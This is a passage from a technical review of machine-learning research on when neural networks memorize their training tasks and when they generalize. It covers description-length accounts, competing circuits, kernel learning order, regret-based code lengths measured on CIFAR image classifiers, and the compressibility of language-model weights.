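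The fitted β also changes with network width, falling exponentially as Wurgaft and colleagues widen the layers. Wider networks also memorize more. The Python programs and their tables stay the same length, so code length can't explain this effect. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret it as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks, which describes the result more than it explains it. K^β also isn't a code length when β is below 1, because giving every program of length K a codeword of length K^β would create too many short codewords and violate the Kraft inequality.

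The fit establishes that behaviour across many settings follows a trade-off between a loss advantage that counts for more as training continues and a penalty that grows with the number of tasks, D. The penalty needn't be description length. The memorizing predictor's K is roughly proportional to D, so K^β is roughly a power of D, and the weight norm or training time needed to store the tasks could grow in much the same way. A direct test would keep D fixed and make the table compressible, for example by generating the urns from a short formula. If code length matters, networks should then return to the memorized urns sooner.

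The fit was also tested under limited conditions. The held-out combinations lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. Wurgaft and colleagues compare only two predictors, on tasks they chose because two are enough. Their detailed comparison uses sequences from the training tasks, and they leave predictions on new tasks to later work. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that good average loss alone can't establish that a network behaves like a Bayesian learner. It compares the ideal predictions with transformers' losses at every context length and with their responses when the data source changes.

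*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta, 2026) derives a similar order of learning without fitting the course of training. Its task closely resembles the urn task, with topics in place of urns and symbols in place of balls. In the theory, a predictor that works on any topic is available early, while one specialized in the training topics emerges only after the number of training symbols exceeds the number of parameters that define the topics. With 512 topics and 32 distinct symbols, that is about 16,000 parameters. This threshold grows in proportion to the number of topics, as the length of a lookup table does, but it comes from how much data the learner needs.

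### A race between circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) attributes the first switch to learning speed. Reddy also worked on the study by Wurgaft and colleagues. Each network trains on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one.

This setting has four competing predictors instead of two. A network can estimate the next state from the sequence or use the sequence to recognize a stored chain. Either way, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. All the networks began by counting how often each state occurred. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized them, while those trained on more chains abruptly learned to count which states followed the current one, a method that also works on new chains.

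Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to competition between memorization and a circuit that counts transitions. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorization slows down as chains are added. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, which also gives it more of the gradient and holds back the other. When the number of chains was close to 94, some networks formed the counting circuit early and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps, although they differed only in their random initialization.

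To test the race explanation, Gibson and colleagues weakened the gradient for one part of the counting circuit without changing the network's architecture or data. The threshold roughly doubled. Code length can't account for this shift, because it hadn't changed for either solution. When they instead gave the network the identity of the chain behind each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold. That result is less decisive, because the MDL account would also predict more memorization. A memorizing network would no longer have to identify the chain, so its loss would fall.

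The later return to memorized chains seems to have a different limit. Networks trained on between about 94 and 7,000 chains learned the rule and then memorized. With D chains, the delay between the two grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)², so it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A second estimate, from the fraction of chains that networks memorized, put the limit at about 5,000. The trade-off of Wurgaft and colleagues has no such cutoff as long as memorizing saves any bits. The limit seems to come from the network's capacity. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues found that it depended mainly on the size of the internal summary of the chain and on the layers that turn this summary into a prediction. Removing one of those layers lowered the limit tenfold.

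### Learning simple statistics first

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the return to memorized tasks without appealing to competing circuits. They studied linear regression with kernel machines, which combine fixed functions of the input and can't develop new features. Each context contains L inputs xᵢ, with outputs yᵢ that depend on a hidden list of d numbers. On average, the sum of yᵢxᵢ is proportional to that hidden list, so multiplying the sum by a new input gives a reasonable prediction. The prediction is a degree-three polynomial because each term multiplies an output, its input and the new input.

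Kernel machines learn low-degree functions first. They start with the average of the training tasks, which requires degree one, and at degree three they learn the prediction above, which approximates ridge regression and works on new tasks. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards those tasks. The general rule is therefore an intermediate stage in learning the memorizing predictor. Networks with fixed random features followed this sequence. Their error on new tasks fell as they learned the degree-three term, then rose after about 10 million samples.

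In this theory, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random set better resembles the full distribution. Turnbull and Simon chose just four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. A random-feature network trained on them generalized almost perfectly and still hadn't memorized them after a billion samples. The four tasks can be stored as only 12 numbers, so storing them would have shortened the total code long before then. But fixed-feature networks are especially slow to memorize, so this result can't be applied directly to transformers.

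Turnbull and Simon therefore also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks. Every set had an average of zero and equal variation in all directions, but the sets differed in kurtosis, which describes how often extreme values occur. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks approached ridge regression and then memorized. They memorized later when the kurtosis was reduced to 30%, and kept generalizing throughout training when it was removed.

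The number of tasks was the same in every set, and small differences in the best achievable loss didn't explain when memorization began. A table of 256 tasks takes about the same number of bits whatever their kurtosis. If the low-kurtosis sets contain each task together with its mirror image, their tables could be half as long, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would predict an earlier switch instead of a later one. Wurgaft and colleagues drew all tasks at random in their experiments, so D, the length of the table and these finer statistics changed together.

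## How closely code length follows generalization across networks

If a short code accompanies good generalization, trained networks with shorter codes should have smaller gaps between training and test error. Yang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They measured code length by regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final trained network. They also proved a theorem connecting regret to the description length of the weights.

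### From regret to the weights

In a prequential code, the connection between regret and the model's description length isn't obvious, because every bit of the message encodes a label. It is simpler in a two-part code, where Alice sends the model outright. Her regret is the number of bits she sends beyond the shortest possible encoding of the data. Those bits include the whole model, so regret is an upper bound on the model's description length, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out.

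For a prequential code, Yang and colleagues imagine that Bob knows the inputs, how labels depend on them, and how Alice trains. In principle, he can work out how likely each possible set of final weights is, averaged over all the labels Alice might have. Weights with probability q then take −log₂ q bits. If training involves random choices, Bob recovers some of these bits by the bits-back argument, and the net cost is the information that the weights carry about the labels. The theorem is that, on average,

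regret ≥ description length of the weights + prequential overhead,

where the overhead is the number of bits by which the prequential code exceeds the shortest possible average code for the labels.

The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as Bob could if he knew the weights and how training produced them. Yang and colleagues note that this condition fails when a network underfits, because the network gives the labels a low probability. It also fails under strong memorization, because Bob could work out Alice's labels almost exactly from the weights. This second case includes a network that has stored its training answers but not yet learned the rule.

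The condition is stricter than these two exceptions suggest, because the result holds on average only if the condition holds for every set of labels that could have led to the same weights. The network's probabilities and Bob's both add up to 1 over all possible sets of labels, so the network's can't all be at least as high as Bob's unless the two distributions are identical.

A weaker result holds without any condition. On average, a prequential message can't be shorter than the information in the labels, and the weights can't carry more information about the labels than that. Average regret can therefore fall below the average description length by at most the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. If the training loss is close to zero, that number is very small, even for a network that has memorized.

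But the upper bound can be far too high. In modular addition, the inputs determine the labels, so if Bob knows that Alice is adding, only one set of labels is possible. A training procedure without random choices can then produce only one set of weights, which takes 0 bits to describe under this code, both while the network is memorizing and after it has learned the rule. All of the regret is overhead, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a lookup table from a rule in this task.

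To reconstruct the weights, Bob needs the complete prequential message, including the bits that regret subtracts, so regret is also not the length of a message he could decode. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the subtraction a heuristic rather than a valid code for the model.

Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on test error from regret. They split a pool of labeled examples at random into a training set and a test set, and their description of a network includes which examples were used for training. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. If there are M possible splits, the chance that a random split puts all the errors in the test set is 1/M. Specifying the split takes log₂ M bits, so the bound can exclude only outcomes less likely than 1/M. It therefore allows a test error of 100% however small the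 regret is, and the case for using regret to predict generalization depends on the experiments.

### Experiments on 639 image networks

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained 20 networks for each of the 27 combinations of three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, using different random seeds and subsets of 15,000 images. To compute the prequential length, they divided each subset into 40 blocks of increasing size.

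The table below shows how regret per example correlates with two generalization gaps: test loss minus training loss, and test classification error minus training classification error. The correlations cover only networks with a training accuracy above 85%. The table also includes two measures from earlier work that used the same settings. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the points follow a straight line, while the rank correlation compares only their order.

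| Measure | Pearson, loss gap | Pearson, error gap | Rank, loss gap | Rank, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Estimated information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Estimated information in the weights and in the network's internal signals | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The second measure estimates how much information the final weights contain about the training set, which is close to their description length as the theorem defines it. The estimate requires fitting a bell curve to a huge number of weights, and Yang and colleagues attribute the measure's weak correlation with generalization to that step, so the information itself may still be related to generalization.

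They also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These networks differed in depth, weight decay or dropout. The Pearson correlations were again at least 0.9.

Three of these networks had negative regret, so their regret can't be an upper bound on any description length. They were underfitted, with a training accuracy below 25%, because Yang and colleagues trained small networks with very strong weight decay. They still fit the pattern of low regret with a small generalization gap, so regret can evidently track the gap even where it can't measure the size of a model.

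### How much of the correlation is built in

Much of the agreement between regret and the loss gap follows from their definitions. Per training example, regret is the loss gap plus the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, so it includes the loss gap it is supposed to predict. Suppose two networks have zero training loss and test losses of 1 and 2 bits. If their prequential codes average 1.5 and 2.6 bits per label, these averages are also their regrets. The excess description lengths are 0.5 and 0.6 bits, so 1 bit of the 1.1-bit difference in regret comes from test loss. If excess description length per example were the same for every network, regret and the loss gap would have a correlation of exactly 1.

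The intermediate networks also resemble the final one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each training set is about 14% larger than the one before. Alice therefore encodes more than half of the labels with networks trained on at least 6,900 of the 15,000 images, and the last 1,800 labels with a network trained on 13,200. Each network also starts from the weights of the previous one. A combination of settings that leads to poor predictions on new images after 13,200 examples will probably still do so after 15,000.

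Regret requires no separate test data, because each block serves as test data before the network trains on it. Yang and colleagues present this as an advantage. A simpler predictor would be the network's loss on the last block before training on it, minus the final training loss. Yang and colleagues don't report how regret compares with this predictor, so their experiments can't show whether adding up the whole code length improves the prediction.

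A code based on the weights would be more independent of test loss, but the one Zhang and Louis (2025) examined in *Position* didn't follow generalization well. They split a bound on test error into its two terms, the training error of a compressed network and a penalty for the network's code length. The code-length term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The compressed network's training error followed its test error and made up most of the bound.

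Correlations across networks can also depend on which settings vary. Zhang and Louis tracked a measure based on the size of the weights as they corrupted more of the training labels, and found that a tenfold change in learning rate reversed its trend. Yang and colleagues used a single initial learning rate in all their experiments.

### What makes a network compressible

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied the compressibility of Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used public checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Later checkpoints generally needed more distinct values, so the models became less compressible as training continued.

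They compared this limit with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. If a large volume of weights works equally well, coarse rounding is more likely to land on weights that still work. For a network with d weights, a rough argument gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

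For much of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). When Urdshals and colleagues also replaced weight matrices with products of narrower ones, checkpoints with higher coefficients usually had to keep more of their weights, though this requirement levelled off late in training for the largest model.

With these estimates, the formula gives unrealistically small sizes. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, and a coefficient of 500 with a tolerance of 0.5 would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are probably far from the true values. The estimated coefficient and the number of values needed also rise together during training, so a strong correlation between them is less surprising.

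The learning rate affects compressibility too. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured how much rounding weights to 4 bits raised the loss of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. After an early rise, the added loss stayed nearly constant through trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) of training at a fixed learning rate. It then increased sharply when the developers lowered the rate, while the loss of the unrounded model fell. In smaller models, the added loss after the rate was lowered was similar whether training had covered 10 billion or 100 billion tokens. A change in compressibility therefore need not reflect how much a network has learned from its data.

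Pythia and SmolLM3 networks became harder to compress while they got better at predicting text. This is consistent with MDL, because a longer model can still give a shorter total code if it saves enough bits on the data. In the theory that Urdshals and colleagues use, the total code length for n examples is approximately n times the loss plus λ ln n, in nats. If one solution's λ is 10 higher than another's and its loss is 0.01 nats lower, its total code is shorter above about 9,100 examples.

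A network with more weights can have a shorter code. Qiu and colleagues have a student network generate samples and train on the ones a teacher network selects. The sender only has to transmit the selections, which take few bits if the two networks make similar predictions. Under this code, larger language models took fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because decoding a larger model uses more computation.

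### Comparing finished networks and following one run

Yang and colleagues measured their CIFAR-10 correlations across fully trained networks that fit correctly labeled photographs but differed in depth, batch size and strength of weight decay. These settings can change both the regret and the generalization gap without one causing the other. They stay fixed during a single grokking run while the network changes.

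Regret from a single pass through the data has a correlation of 0.92 with generalization across networks. But it hardly changes when a network groks, even though the generalization gap falls from several bits per example to almost nothing. A high correlation across networks therefore doesn't mean the measure can detect when a single network switches from memorizing to using a rule.

One could instead calculate a separate regret for each stopping time by retraining all the intermediate networks for that number of steps. This regret would fall once training was long enough for those networks to learn the rule. But it would fall because they had started to predict new labels correctly, so it could be used to detect generalization but not to explain it.

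Qiu and colleagues tracked code length during a single training run and related it to overfitting. When they trained a language model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its code kept growing. The resulting bound on test loss was lowest after about one pass through the data, then rose as the model memorized more of the text. But this code can only get longer, because it keeps the bits for information that the network later loses. If a network memorized a table and then replaced it with a rule, its code would include the bits for both.

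Whether measurements of the weights rise or fall during a run depends on what the network is learning. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' complexity measure fell when networks grokked and rose when they overfitted, as one would expect if stored answers take more bits than a rule. In Pythia, the number of values needed to store each weight rose while the models were still improving. Generalization can improve while the code gets shorter, if the network is replacing stored answers with a rule, or while it gets longer, if the network is still learning new facts.
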